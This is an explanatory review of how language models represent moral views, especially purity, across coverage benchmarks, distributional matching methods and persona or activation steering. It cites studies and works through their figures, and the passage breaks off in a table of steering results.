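Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarize the models' coverage as 0.35 to 0.41, typically about three views out of seven or eight. A reply that represented exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it, coverage rises to 0.687, so pooling their replies would still have missed nearly a third of the views.

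The differences between models are mostly too small to be reliable, and the ranking depends on the topic. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday questions and last on political ones. A good score on either set is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a question about the dead.

Low coverage doesn't always mean that a reply left a view out. The largest group contained 52% of participants on average, so a reply that satisfied only that group would have had a weighted coverage of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored below this, but it seems unlikely that these models failed to mention the most common view so often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups are noisier, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it. Some participants may also have found their view in the reply but thought it was badly expressed.

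Some of the groups are tiny. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 views, two of which accounted for 82% of participants. Representing one more view raised weighted coverage by about 0.016, or one person in sixty. Keeping such small groups helps minority concerns, because no cut-off excludes a view with 5% support. But it also means that a single participant's rating can determine whether a model gets credit for a view.

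Models whose replies people see as politically neutral may do worse on coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the models' coverage scores on the political questions with ratings from another study, Model Slant, in which people judged which replies leaned toward one party. Across the seven models in both studies, the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41. One explanation is that a bland centrist answer offends nobody but represents few people, while a reply that lays out several positions gives readers more to object to. However, with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

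### What the benchmark can say about purity

OvertonBench doesn't support any finding about purity, because none of its 45 questions describes an act that degrades or defiles without harming anyone and asks whether it is wrong. Several of its everyday questions are about religion and family, such as whether God exists, whether there is life after death, whether children should look after elderly parents, and what people think about cheating in relationships. A participant might bring up purity when answering some of these.

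The political questions are a little more relevant to purity, because some people's views on gay conversion therapy and trans rights may rest partly on it. On trans rights, the algorithm found three views, and four of the eight replies covered none of them. But nobody has sorted the groups by moral foundation, so the missing views could rest on purity, fairness, authority or something else.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could label the participants' written answers by moral foundation. Adding questions about purity would be better. With 60 participants per question, about nine would hold a view that has 15% support, which is enough to detect a large failure but not to rank models. The participants also rated ready-made replies, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model's answers narrow once it has information about the user's beliefs.

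Using a model as the judge would be cheaper but riskier for purity. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions from their written answers and their ratings of the other seven replies. When they replaced the human ratings with these predictions, one model at a time, the models ranked much as they had under the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.88. But the individual predictions were only slightly more accurate than averaging the person's other ratings (off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70), so much of their accuracy probably came from knowing how generously each person rated.

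Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges' ratings against human ratings, particularly for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. Judges are likely to be weak on purity, since Yan and colleagues found that models generally did worse on it than on care and fairness. A judge with the same weakness as the model it grades could fail to detect that an answer leaves out purity-based views.

### Training one model to cover more views

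In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several views without being asked. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations with moral perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicates, had a model add perspectives to situations with fewer than five, and used the resulting perspectives as the reference views.

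After some initial training on example replies, the model writes a group of replies to each question, first listing its perspectives and then summarizing them. A program scores each reply roughly as follows:

R = 1.5 × (reference views matched / all reference views) + 0.3 × (distinct views listed / all views listed) + up to 0.2 for correct formatting

(In practice, the first two parts rise in steps.) Training then makes a reply more likely if its reward R is above the group's average and less likely if it is below:

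advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Fu and colleagues use a sentence-similarity model to decide what counts as a match. Each listed view can match only one reference view, and the two must be each other's closest counterparts. Without this rule, one vague sentence could earn credit for several reference views, partly because reference views on the same question share a lot of wording.

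Suppose the references for the composting question are the five views in the table. A well-formatted reply that listed four distinct views, three of them matching references, would score 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. A reply that listed only the three matching views would also score 1.4. The extra view doesn't lower the reward, even if nobody holds it, because the reward includes coverage and distinctness but not validity.

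The distinctness term does matter, however. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the replies kept getting longer during training without covering more of the references, whereas length leveled off when they kept it.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2 on the paper's own test set, where the score is the average probability, in percent, that a reply entails a reference view. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 when told to give multiple perspectives. But on the OvertonBench questions, with a Gemini model as judge, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained Qwen model, 0.441 to 0.428. The untrained Qwen model scored 0.337 when told to give multiple perspectives. So the training clearly helps small models, but part of their lead on the first test probably comes from training on similar data. A developer with a strong model may get similar results from a good prompt.

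None of these results is broken down by moral foundation. The training can reward the desecration view only if that view appears among the references, and Fu and colleagues warn that the data may favor the values of majority groups. If the model that wrote the references recast concerns about purity as concerns about harm, training on them would teach other models to do the same.

### Purity restated as harm

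A reply to the woman might say, "Some relatives may find composting distressing." This acknowledges an objection but replaces her claim about what composting does to her mother with one about how the family would feel. It therefore shouldn't count as covering her view, but whether it does depends on who or what scores the reply.

When people who hold a view do the rating, as in OvertonBench, they can give such a sentence a low score. But OvertonBench groups people by their votes on statements, so the groups may reflect their conclusions more than their reasons. Suppose six people oppose composting because it would upset the family, and three because it would defile the body. If all nine agreed with statements like "it would be wrong to do this to her", they might be put in one group. If the six then gave the sentence a 5 and the three gave it a 2, the average would be 4.0, and the view would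 count as covered.

Automated scoring offers less protection. In Fu and colleagues' system, the sentence about distress can match only one reference, so it can't count as expressing both a harm view and a purity view. But if the references included no separate view about the family's feelings, the sentence might match the desecration view because no other reference was closer. Nobody has tested how often this happens.

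Some evidence suggests that people notice this substitution. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected participants' reasons for disliking AI responses. One category was the "technocratic framing of moral issues", meaning cost-benefit reasoning applied to an ethical question without engaging with its moral side. The category isn't specific to purity, but it would include a reply that answers "this degrades her" by discussing health risks and family stress.

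The simplest test would be to have people with purity concerns rate two versions of the same reply, one that gives the purity reason in its own terms and one that restates it as harm. If the ratings were similar, the restatement would matter less than it seems to. If the restated version scored much lower, coverage figures from automated judges would need correcting before anyone used them to measure coverage of purity.

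### False balance

Giving several views can mislead people if one is much better supported than the others. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window could produce this false balance. Participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also complained of false balance, both when the evidence was lopsided and when a response blurred serious harms it should have weighed explicitly.

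Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models in 2024 struggled to do this. This would work well for empirical questions if the model got the figures right, but the figures would be less clearly useful for moral ones. Learning that 15% of people share the woman's feeling might reassure or pressure her, but it wouldn't show whether she is right.

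A better reply is to separate facts from moral judgments before applying the window, which is meant for questions without an established correct answer. If someone prefers natural medicines to chemically identical human-made ones, a model should say plainly that the two have the same effects. It can then add that some people still object to the human-made version on moral grounds. Popular support should be enough to include a moral view like this one, but presenting the factual claim that natural medicines work better as a reasonable view would be false balance, however many people believed it.

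Some people think purity isn't a genuine moral concern and would see any mention of it as false balance. This objection seems weak for composting, because some people do see it as desecration, and reporting that does very little harm to people who disagree. The objection is much stronger when the purity view is that some group of people is degraded or unclean, because members of that group will read the reply too. A developer could consistently include the first kind of view and exclude the second, but would need to justify this by the harm of including the second, since a rule against views that lack evidence would exclude both.

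## Matching a population's spread of moral judgments

An answer that sets out several views doesn't show how many people hold each one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each view about as often as the population does, so the proportions are visible only over many conversations. Even a perfect match would be an odd way to advise one person. One recent method brings models' moral judgments much closer to those of an online community, but its list of values includes nothing about purity. Models' estimates of how much people in other nations care about purity also tend to be too low.

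### Measuring the mismatch

In symbols, the total variation distance between a population and a model is

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, Q(y) is the share of the model's replies that give it, and the sum runs over all the answers. The half is there because every surplus reply under one answer is missing from another. The result is the smallest share of the model's replies that would have to change for the two to match.

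The distance doesn't depend on which answers are wrong. Here are two imaginary models next to the invented survey about composting:

| Answer | Population | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It harms no one | 45% | 65% | 25% |
| The mother's wishes decide | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| It is good for the earth | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| It desecrates the body | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Religious law forbids it | 5% | 0% | 5% |
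| Distance from the population | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model A and Model B get the same score, even though Model A never calls composting wrong and Model B gives both purity views exactly as often as people do. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model ever gives the rarer answers that people give.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the total variation distance is the gap between two percentages. For graded answers, such as wrongness from 0 to 4, it ignores how far apart the answers are. If everyone rates an act 3, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 0 both get the maximum distance of 1. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses total variation for unordered options and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers would have to move to match, so the two models would score 1 and 3.

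Researchers also have to estimate the model's shares. They can read them off its token probabilities, sample many replies, or ask it to state the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods are not interchangeable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to formatting changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A small difference between two models' distances may therefore mean very little.

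### Everyday dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of moral judgments in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether it was wrong. Each reply they used gives a verdict and a reason.

Models might have memorized these posts in training, and they tend to favor the narrator. To reduce both problems, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral account, and kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. On the original posts, models matched the forum well when over 90% of people supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90% condemned the narrator. People who ask a chatbot for moral advice usually tell their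 own side, so models may match people less well in real conversations than in this test.

The researchers asked each of ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the humans' share. The average gap ranged from 23 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 34 for DBRX Instruct. Giving the models an age and gender drawn from the forum's users didn't help much. A "council" that pooled verdicts from all the models had the smallest average gap, at 22 points.

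The gap grew as people disagreed more. Where opinion was almost evenly split, the council was off by about 30 points and the GPT models by about 34. Some of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 5 points where people split 95 to 5, and by 45 points where they split 55 to 45. The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this model's average gap would be about 25 points. GPT-4o-mini's average gap was also 25 points, so it did no better on this measure.

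Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used an existing model to extract 3,783 different expressions of values from the explanations. They grouped these by similarity, had GPT-4o-mini label the groups and remove redundant ones, and had five people correct the result, which left 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten were the same, so the models mostly cited values that people also cite often, and rarely cited others. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

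### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues tried to close this gap with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It leaves the model unchanged and varies the values it judges by:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. Call these overall frequencies G₀.
2. For each topic t, derive a set of frequencies G_t that can differ somewhat from the overall one: G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). (A Dirichlet distribution generates whole sets of shares that add up to 1, and α controls how closely they stay to G₀.)
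3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, draw 32 value profiles from its topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model one profile at a time, tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile, and record its verdict.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

If a value has an overall share g, then under this Dirichlet distribution its share within a topic has a standard deviation of

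√(g(1 − g) / (α + 1))

For autonomy, with g = 0.055, this is about 7 points when α is 10 and 3 points when α is 50. A low α therefore makes the topic profiles noisy, while a high α makes them all look alike. Russo and colleagues used 10, which gave the smallest gap of the five settings they tried.

The method reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, which the researchers calculated as a 64.3% improvement. The top ten values' share of the models' mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The model reached different conclusions when it weighed different values, and it wasn't simply copying the human answers, because the profiles contain no verdicts.

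The headline figure is probably somewhat too high, because Russo and colleagues seem to have compared settings of α on the same dilemmas that produced it. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%, which is probably a better guide to how the method would do elsewhere.

The other reason is that one of the results looks too good. For the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5. But a model with exactly the right probability of saying "acceptable" on an evenly split dilemma would still miss by about 7 points on average over 32 tries, just as 32 coin tosses rarely give exactly 16 heads. So 5 points is better than a perfect model should manage, unless the averaging differed from the description. The 8-point overall figure is more plausible, since chance alone would account for a gap of nearly 6.

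### A list of values without purity

None of the 60 values is about purity or the sacred, though the list includes punctuality, convenience and artistic integrity. (The printed list has only 59 values. The missing one is presumably honesty, which appears in the results.) The closest are tradition, cultural respect, discipline and marital respect, and someone could hold any of these without thinking that anything can be defiled.

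Purity may be missing from the published list because the dilemmas gave people little reason to mention it. The examples concern things like a disciplinary write-up at work and a fiancé who ignores his partner on a date. But the researchers may also have lost some purity reasons when they merged similar expressions and removed those that didn't fit. Readers can't tell from the list which happened.

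In either case, Dynamic Moral Profiling could never produce a profile that includes the belief that the body is sacred. A model with a profile heavy in tradition might still call composting wrong. If it did so in 20% of runs, the verdicts would match the invented population perfectly, but none of the replies would give the woman's reason. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that matching how often people give an answer doesn't show that a model has recovered why they give it.

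Russo and colleagues also tested a version that includes purity. They replaced the 60 values with the six moral foundations, once by having GPT-4 sort the values into foundations and once by using a dictionary of morally loaded words. Neither method did better than the existing baselines. They conclude that the foundations are too broad to guide a model well, which seems right for this forum. But the result is weak evidence about purity, because the dilemmas rarely raise it and the 60 values include none about purity, so GPT-4 had almost nothing to sort under that heading. A fairer test would use dilemmas about sex, food, the body and the dead, and collect people's reasons for their judgments.

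### Training on survey answers

Other researchers change the model itself by training it on survey results. Training on a single correct answer teaches a model to favor the most common one. Training for distributional fit uses all the shares as the target. A standard way to do this is to minimize the cross-entropy

L = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

which is lowest when the model's shares Q equal the population's shares P. If 20% of people call composting wrong, a model that says so 20% of the time has a loss of 0.50, and one that says so 1% of the time has a loss of 0.93. The training therefore penalizes a model for dropping a minority answer, in proportion to the size of the minority.

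Recent projects differ mainly in the data they use. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) covers 92 questions from three surveys, 40 of them from the World Values Survey, with 4,500 human answer distributions for different demographic groups. *AlignSurvey* (2025) includes models specialized for survey work and also measures how much general-purpose models' answers differ from people's on three surveys. Adding a few examples to the prompt, without training, reduced the Wasserstein distance by 7% to 16% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the mismatch remained.

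Multiple-choice surveys are also easier to match than open-ended answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses both multiple-choice opinion questions and Family Feud, a game show that asks people for short answers in their own words. Family Feud is much harder because the model has no list of options to spread its probability over. Moral advice is presumably harder still, since two long replies can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

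Wu and Bodhwani point out that training can't supply answers nobody collected. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart share 13 questions about whether an act is ever justifiable. Some cover casual sex and prostitution, which are close to purity, but none covers how to treat the dead. A model trained on them could learn how Italians and Indonesians judge sex outside marriage without learning what either group thinks about composting human bodies.

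### Whose judgments to match

The value of distributional pluralism depends on the reference population. Russo and colleagues used r/AmITheAsshole, an English-speaking and mostly Western forum whose users like to judge strangers in public. A model that matched the forum perfectly would reproduce only the range of opinion among those users.

The choice of population can determine whether a model's emphasis on purity needs to be raised or lowered. *AI Psychometrics* compared an older generation of models with politically moderate Americans on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and found that the models put more emphasis on purity, loyalty and authority. Two Qwen models likewise scored above the Norwegian average on purity. To match these populations, a developer would have to lower the models' purity scores, although the same scores might be too low for a more religious country.

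*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026) tested whether models can already reproduce how opinion varies when told only which country to represent. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The researchers took MFQ-2 answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries and weighted them to match each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked models, ten times per question, how the average person in each country would answer the same statements.

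The models underestimated purity and equality in most countries, particularly less Westernized ones. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. To measure the overall error for a country, the researchers used the Euclidean distance across the six foundations:

d = √(Σ (model's estimate − human average)²)

The mismatch between the models' moral judgments and people's was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. These models are therefore likely to misjudge a purity-minded population.

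The finding held up in several checks. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and queried the models, both in the local languages, and the models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The researchers found a similar pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The human sample came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated and globally connected people. If such people care less about purity than other people in their countries, as they probably do, the true underestimate is bigger than the reported one.

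The study is limited evidence about current systems because it tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama models and Gemini Pro, which newer models have since replaced. It also measured models' estimates of other people's moral views rather than the models' own default profile. A model could underestimate how much Moroccans value purity because it has little information about Morocco, whatever weight its own judgments give purity. Distributional pluralism, though, depends on these estimates. A model that estimates that 5% of a population would object to composting can't reproduce the true figure of 20% unless someone supplies the data.

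A model can match a population's average more easily than its distribution. Suppose a country's average purity score is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone might score 3, or half might score 1 and half 5. A model that always answered 3 would have the right average in both cases, but in the second it would match nobody's score.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with surveys from up to 55 countries and found that the best models' answers correlated strongly with the survey answers, though more strongly for Western regions than for others. But a model that halved every country's rate of disapproval would get every rate wrong and still correlate perfectly with the survey.

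### Asking in another language

Another hope is that a model asked in Arabic will answer as Arabic speakers would, because it learned Arabic from what they wrote. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times in each. These are the average purity scores, from 1 to 5:

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo |
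| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 2.83 | 3.75 | 2.85 | 1.82 |
| Chinese | 2.77 | 2.72 | 1.81 | 2.57 |
| English | 3.18 | 3.35 | 2.67 | 2.61 |
| Farsi | 3.44 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.64 | 3.44 | 2.70 | 3.39 |
| Japanese | 3.19 | 3.57 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Russian | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| Spanish | 2.74 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.21 |

Language affects purity scores, but the effect depends on the model. Switching from English to Arabic raises GPT-4o-mini's purity score by 0.40 and lowers Mistral NeMo's by 0.79. These two shifts can't both accurately represent the same Arabic speakers. Aksoy reports that all four models score higher on purity in the Western languages, but the table shows the opposite for GPT-4o-mini (an average of 3.21 in the Western languages and 3.47 in the others), so the paper's summary probably has those two averages swapped.

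Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. Purity and equality were the only foundations on which all four models differed significantly from people, the same two that Zewail and colleagues found models underestimating. The overlap may be a coincidence, since one study asked models for their own answers and the other asked them to estimate other people's.

The models' answers also vary too little. GPT-4o-mini's purity score in English had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the 100 repetitions, so about 95% of its scores fell between roughly 3.05 and 3.65. People in a real population would probably disagree more than this about chastity and virginity.

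Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, ran a broader comparison with a single model, GPT-4o-mini. They gave it the 13 questions shared by the two values surveys, in the languages that the surveys used in each country, and asked it to rate each act from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Its answers varied by language but didn't preserve the differences between countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around the range typical of Western countries, whatever the language. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere, so only the clustering is a safe conclusion.)

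This group of questions is the closest to purity in the study, though it also involves autonomy and the protection of life. The clustering didn't extend to political violence, where the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did. On cheating and bribery, the model condemned nearly everything in every country.

Language alone cannot identify a population. The surveys used only Spanish in both Argentina and Guatemala, so a model that relies on language cannot tell them apart. Naming the country is more precise and often helps. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an evaluation of 107 countries in which prompts naming a culture reduced bias for 71% to 81% of them, but not for the rest.

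### Errors hidden by averages

Even with accurate data for a country, a model can match the national figure by ignoring every difference within the country. Suppose that a quarter of a population is devout, that 62% of devout people call composting wrong, and that 6% of everyone else does. The national figure is

0.25 × 0.62 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.155 + 0.045 = 0.20

A model that says "wrong" 20% of the time to everyone matches this exactly.

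| Group | People who say "wrong" | Model says "wrong" | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devout (25%) | 62% | 20% | 42 points too low |
| Everyone else (75%) | 6% | 20% | 14 points too high |
| Whole population | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.42 and 0.14 within the two groups. Averaged across people, the within-group distance is 21 points, almost as large as the 22-point gap that Russo and colleagues set out to fix.

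On purity questions, a good fit to the national distribution is especially likely to hide errors for particular groups, because purity concerns cluster in particular communities. Researchers who report a good fit on a purity question should therefore report it separately for religious and secular people, along with the error for the group the model matches worst.

However, estimates for smaller groups require more data. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 250 would be devout, and the 62% figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If only 25 of them belonged to a particular denomination, the margin for that denomination would be about 19 points, and a model that closely matched its figure would mostly be matching sampling noise. Wu and Bodhwani suggest pooling information across related groups when samples are small and stating the assumptions.

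A model can also exaggerate differences between groups. One that called composting wrong 95% of the time when representing devout people would overstate their objection by 33 points and leave out most of the 38% who don't object. Wu and Bodhwani describe a measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, that tests whether a model flattens or exaggerates differences between countries. The same test would make sense for religious and secular people within one country.

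### Moral advice as a lottery

Even if someone solved all these problems and built a model that matched its population perfectly, the woman asking about her mother would have only a one-in-five chance of hearing that composting is wrong. If she did hear it, her brother might ask a minute later and hear that it's fine.

Because the answers are random, people can also keep asking until they get the one they want. In the invented survey, 55% of people approve of composting, so someone who wants permission has a 91% chance of getting it within three tries, and someone who wants to hear that it's wrong has a 67% chance within five.

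Nor would matching give more people an answer they agree with. Consider only whether the model says "wrong". A default that never says so agrees with the 80% of people who don't call composting wrong. A model that says "wrong" at random 20% of the time agrees with

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

or 68% of them. Devout people do slightly better under matching, with agreement rising from 38% to 43%, but everyone else drops from 94% to 76%. Agreeing with people isn't the same as advising them well. Still, if the goal is to serve people with purity concerns, a method that gives most of the "wrong" answers to people who don't share those concerns is a poor way to achieve it.

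The best defense of the lottery is its effect on society rather than on individuals. If millions of people ask the same model and all hear that harmless acts are fine, the model could gradually shift public opinion toward that view. Vicario and colleagues raise this possibility for models whose judgments differ from those of the population using them. A matched model would give advice in the same proportions as the population's opinions, so purity views wouldn't disappear just because they're in the minority.

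This is a real advantage, but the model could get much of it without randomness by describing the mix in a single reply. Russo and colleagues built a similar version of their method, which combines several value profiles into one answer. They had 100 people each compare five such answers with ordinary ones. People rated the combined answers as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and as about equally clear. They preferred the combined answers in 51.6% of comparisons, or about 258 of 500. Russo and colleagues report this preference as statistically significant, but a margin of 16 in 500 could easily be due to chance.

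Matching makes more sense when nobody is asking for advice. For example, a city council considering whether to allow human composting might first test its survey questions on a simulated population. The answers need to vary randomly here, because a simulated sample in which everyone agrees would be useless. But the simulation would still have the errors described above, so a model that underestimates purity concerns would also underestimate opposition to composting. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail warns social scientists not to replace human participants with models. Simulation seems reasonable for testing a question's wording but not for predicting the survey's result.

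Auditing is the safer use, because the human figures come from surveys and the model doesn't have to give users random answers. An auditor could ask a model about composting a thousand times, count how often it answers "wrong", and compare this with survey results for devout people and for everyone else. A model that gives advice shouldn't necessarily match either group. But if it never answers "wrong" and never mentions desecration, the auditor has found that it omits a view held by 15% of the population.

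## Steering a model toward a stated moral profile

Steering tells the model which values to reflect instead of leaving them to chance. If the woman asking about composting says that she regards the body as sacred after death, the model can start from that belief in every answer. Models respond strongly to such instructions, and their purity scores tend to move more than their scores on any other foundation. There is much less evidence that steered models answer as people who hold the stated view would. The most direct comparison suggests that models told to answer as conservatives exaggerate how much conservatives care about purity.

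Movement is how far steering shifts a model from its default. Steering fidelity is how closely the steered model matches what holders of the stated perspective say. Suppose people who regard dead bodies as sacred average 3.8 on a purity scale from 1 to 5, and a model's default score is 2.5. One steering method raises the model's score to 3.6 and another raises it to 4.8. The second method moves the model about twice as far, but it misses the group's average by 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the first. A researcher who had only the model's scores could measure movement but not fidelity, and might well prefer the second method.

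### Instructions and vectors

The simplest way to steer a model is to write down the moral profile it should reflect. A user can state a belief in the conversation, or a company can put a persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. This works with any model, and anyone can read the instruction. The model still has to infer what the profile implies for a given question.

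The other way is to change the model's activations directly, which requires access to its internals. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a direction in the activations at one layer. To build one for purity, a researcher

1. collects examples of purity violations and a contrasting set, such as breaches of ordinary convention
2. runs every example through the model and records the activations at the chosen layer
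3. averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other

v = (average for purity violations) − (average for contrasting examples)

While the model answers a question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to its activations h:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, the purity examples might average (0.9, 0.4) and the contrasting ones (0.3, 0.4). The vector would be the difference, (0.6, 0). With α = 1, adding it to an activation of (0.2, 0.7) would give (0.8, 0.7).

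The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. This is a particular problem for purity, because a vector built from the disgusting acts in the vignettes may partly represent disgust. Adding it might make a model sound revolted by composting, even though the woman's objection comes from reverence for her mother.

### Norwegian respondents as the target

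*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* tried both methods on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The human data came from 1,282 Norwegians who answered the same questionnaire in a web panel in 2021. The Norwegian version scores each answer from 1 to 6, so each foundation's total ranges from 6 to 36. The respondents averaged 26.7 on care, 27.0 on fairness, 21.6 on loyalty, 22.0 on authority and 20.0 on purity.

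Two of the questionnaire's items only test whether someone is paying attention. In the original English version, one asks whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong, and the other says it is better to do good than to do bad. A model passed if it was at least as likely as the human respondents (92.2%) to answer both sensibly. The smallest Qwen model and both versions of the Norwegian model NorMistral failed, which was half the models tested. The exact threshold hardly matters, since no model's pass rate ever fell between 37.2% and 93.8%.

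Without this check, the failures would have looked like successes, because their scores were close to the Norwegian averages on every foundation. A model can easily get such scores by accident. For example, a model that averaged 3.5 on every question, regardless of the question's content, would score 21 on purity, one point from the Norwegian average.

Only Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B passed, and Qwen3-8B did so only when the answer scale ran in its usual order. By default, Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, compared with the Norwegians' 20.0, and Qwen3-8B was too high by a similar amount. Gemma was close to the Norwegians on purity but about six points too high on care and fairness. A general instruction to take purity more seriously would therefore make all three match the Norwegians less closely.

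To summarize how far a model was from the Norwegian average, the researchers used the squared Mahalanobis distance, d². It measures the gap on each foundation relative to how much Norwegians vary on it, and also takes account of which foundations go together. For example, Norwegians who score high on purity usually score high on authority too (the correlation is 0.65). Considering only these two foundations, a model one standard deviation too high on purity alone would have a d² of

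1 / (1 − 0.65²) = 1.73

and a model one standard deviation too high on both would have a d² of

2 / (1 + 0.65) = 1.21

The second model has more errors but counts as closer because its profile is more common among Norwegians. For scale, individual Norwegians have an average d² of about 5 from their national average when all five foundations are included.

### A short Nordic persona

The main persona told each model that it was an adult Norwegian, randomly chosen for a survey, who was probably somewhat better educated than average, lived in a Nordic welfare society and had a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians. It also said that the respondent answered honestly and attentively. It contained no survey results and named no foundations. (The researchers excluded a third version of the persona because it stated that Norwegians put somewhat more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty,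 authority and purity.)

| Model | Default d² | d² with persona | Reduction in d² | Reduction in plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% | 52% |

The persona reduced the models' squared distance from the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%. The last column gives the reduction in distance itself, which is 25% to 52% and still large for a few sentences of instruction.

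It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from representing Norwegians accurately. The persona included an instruction to be moderate, and the Norwegian averages for loyalty, authority and purity are within about a point of the middle of the scale. A model could get closer on these foundations by following that instruction without knowing anything about Norway. The researchers also designed the persona with this sample in mind and didn't test it on another. Reversing the order of the answer scale cut Gemma's default d² from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42, so a change in formatting had about as much effect as the persona. The table averages over both orders for these two models, but only the usual order was available for Qwen3-8B.

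The persona also affected whether Qwen3-8B engaged with the questions. With the scale reversed, the model passed the attention check about 30% of the time without the persona and about 98% with it. The researchers take this as a sign that, for some models, the questionnaire may not measure anything stable until the model is given a persona. If so, it makes little sense to say that the persona corrects a default profile, since the model had no coherent one.

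The more serious limitation for purity is that the study gives only overall distances after the model was given the persona, so it doesn't show how much of Qwen3-14B's 6.7-point purity gap closed. The researchers also wrote a separate persona for the binding foundations, and switching between it and one for care and fairness moved the three models' scores by 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60. But the binding persona describes loyalty to family, respect for institutions and the preservation of tradition, and doesn't mention purity.

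### A vector from one pair of sentences

The same study built steering vectors from single pairs of sentences. One sentence in the loyalty pair expressed deep loyalty to family, group and country, and the other expressed a readiness to betray them. Here is what happened to Gemma, with the answer scale in its usual order:

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
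| Default | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
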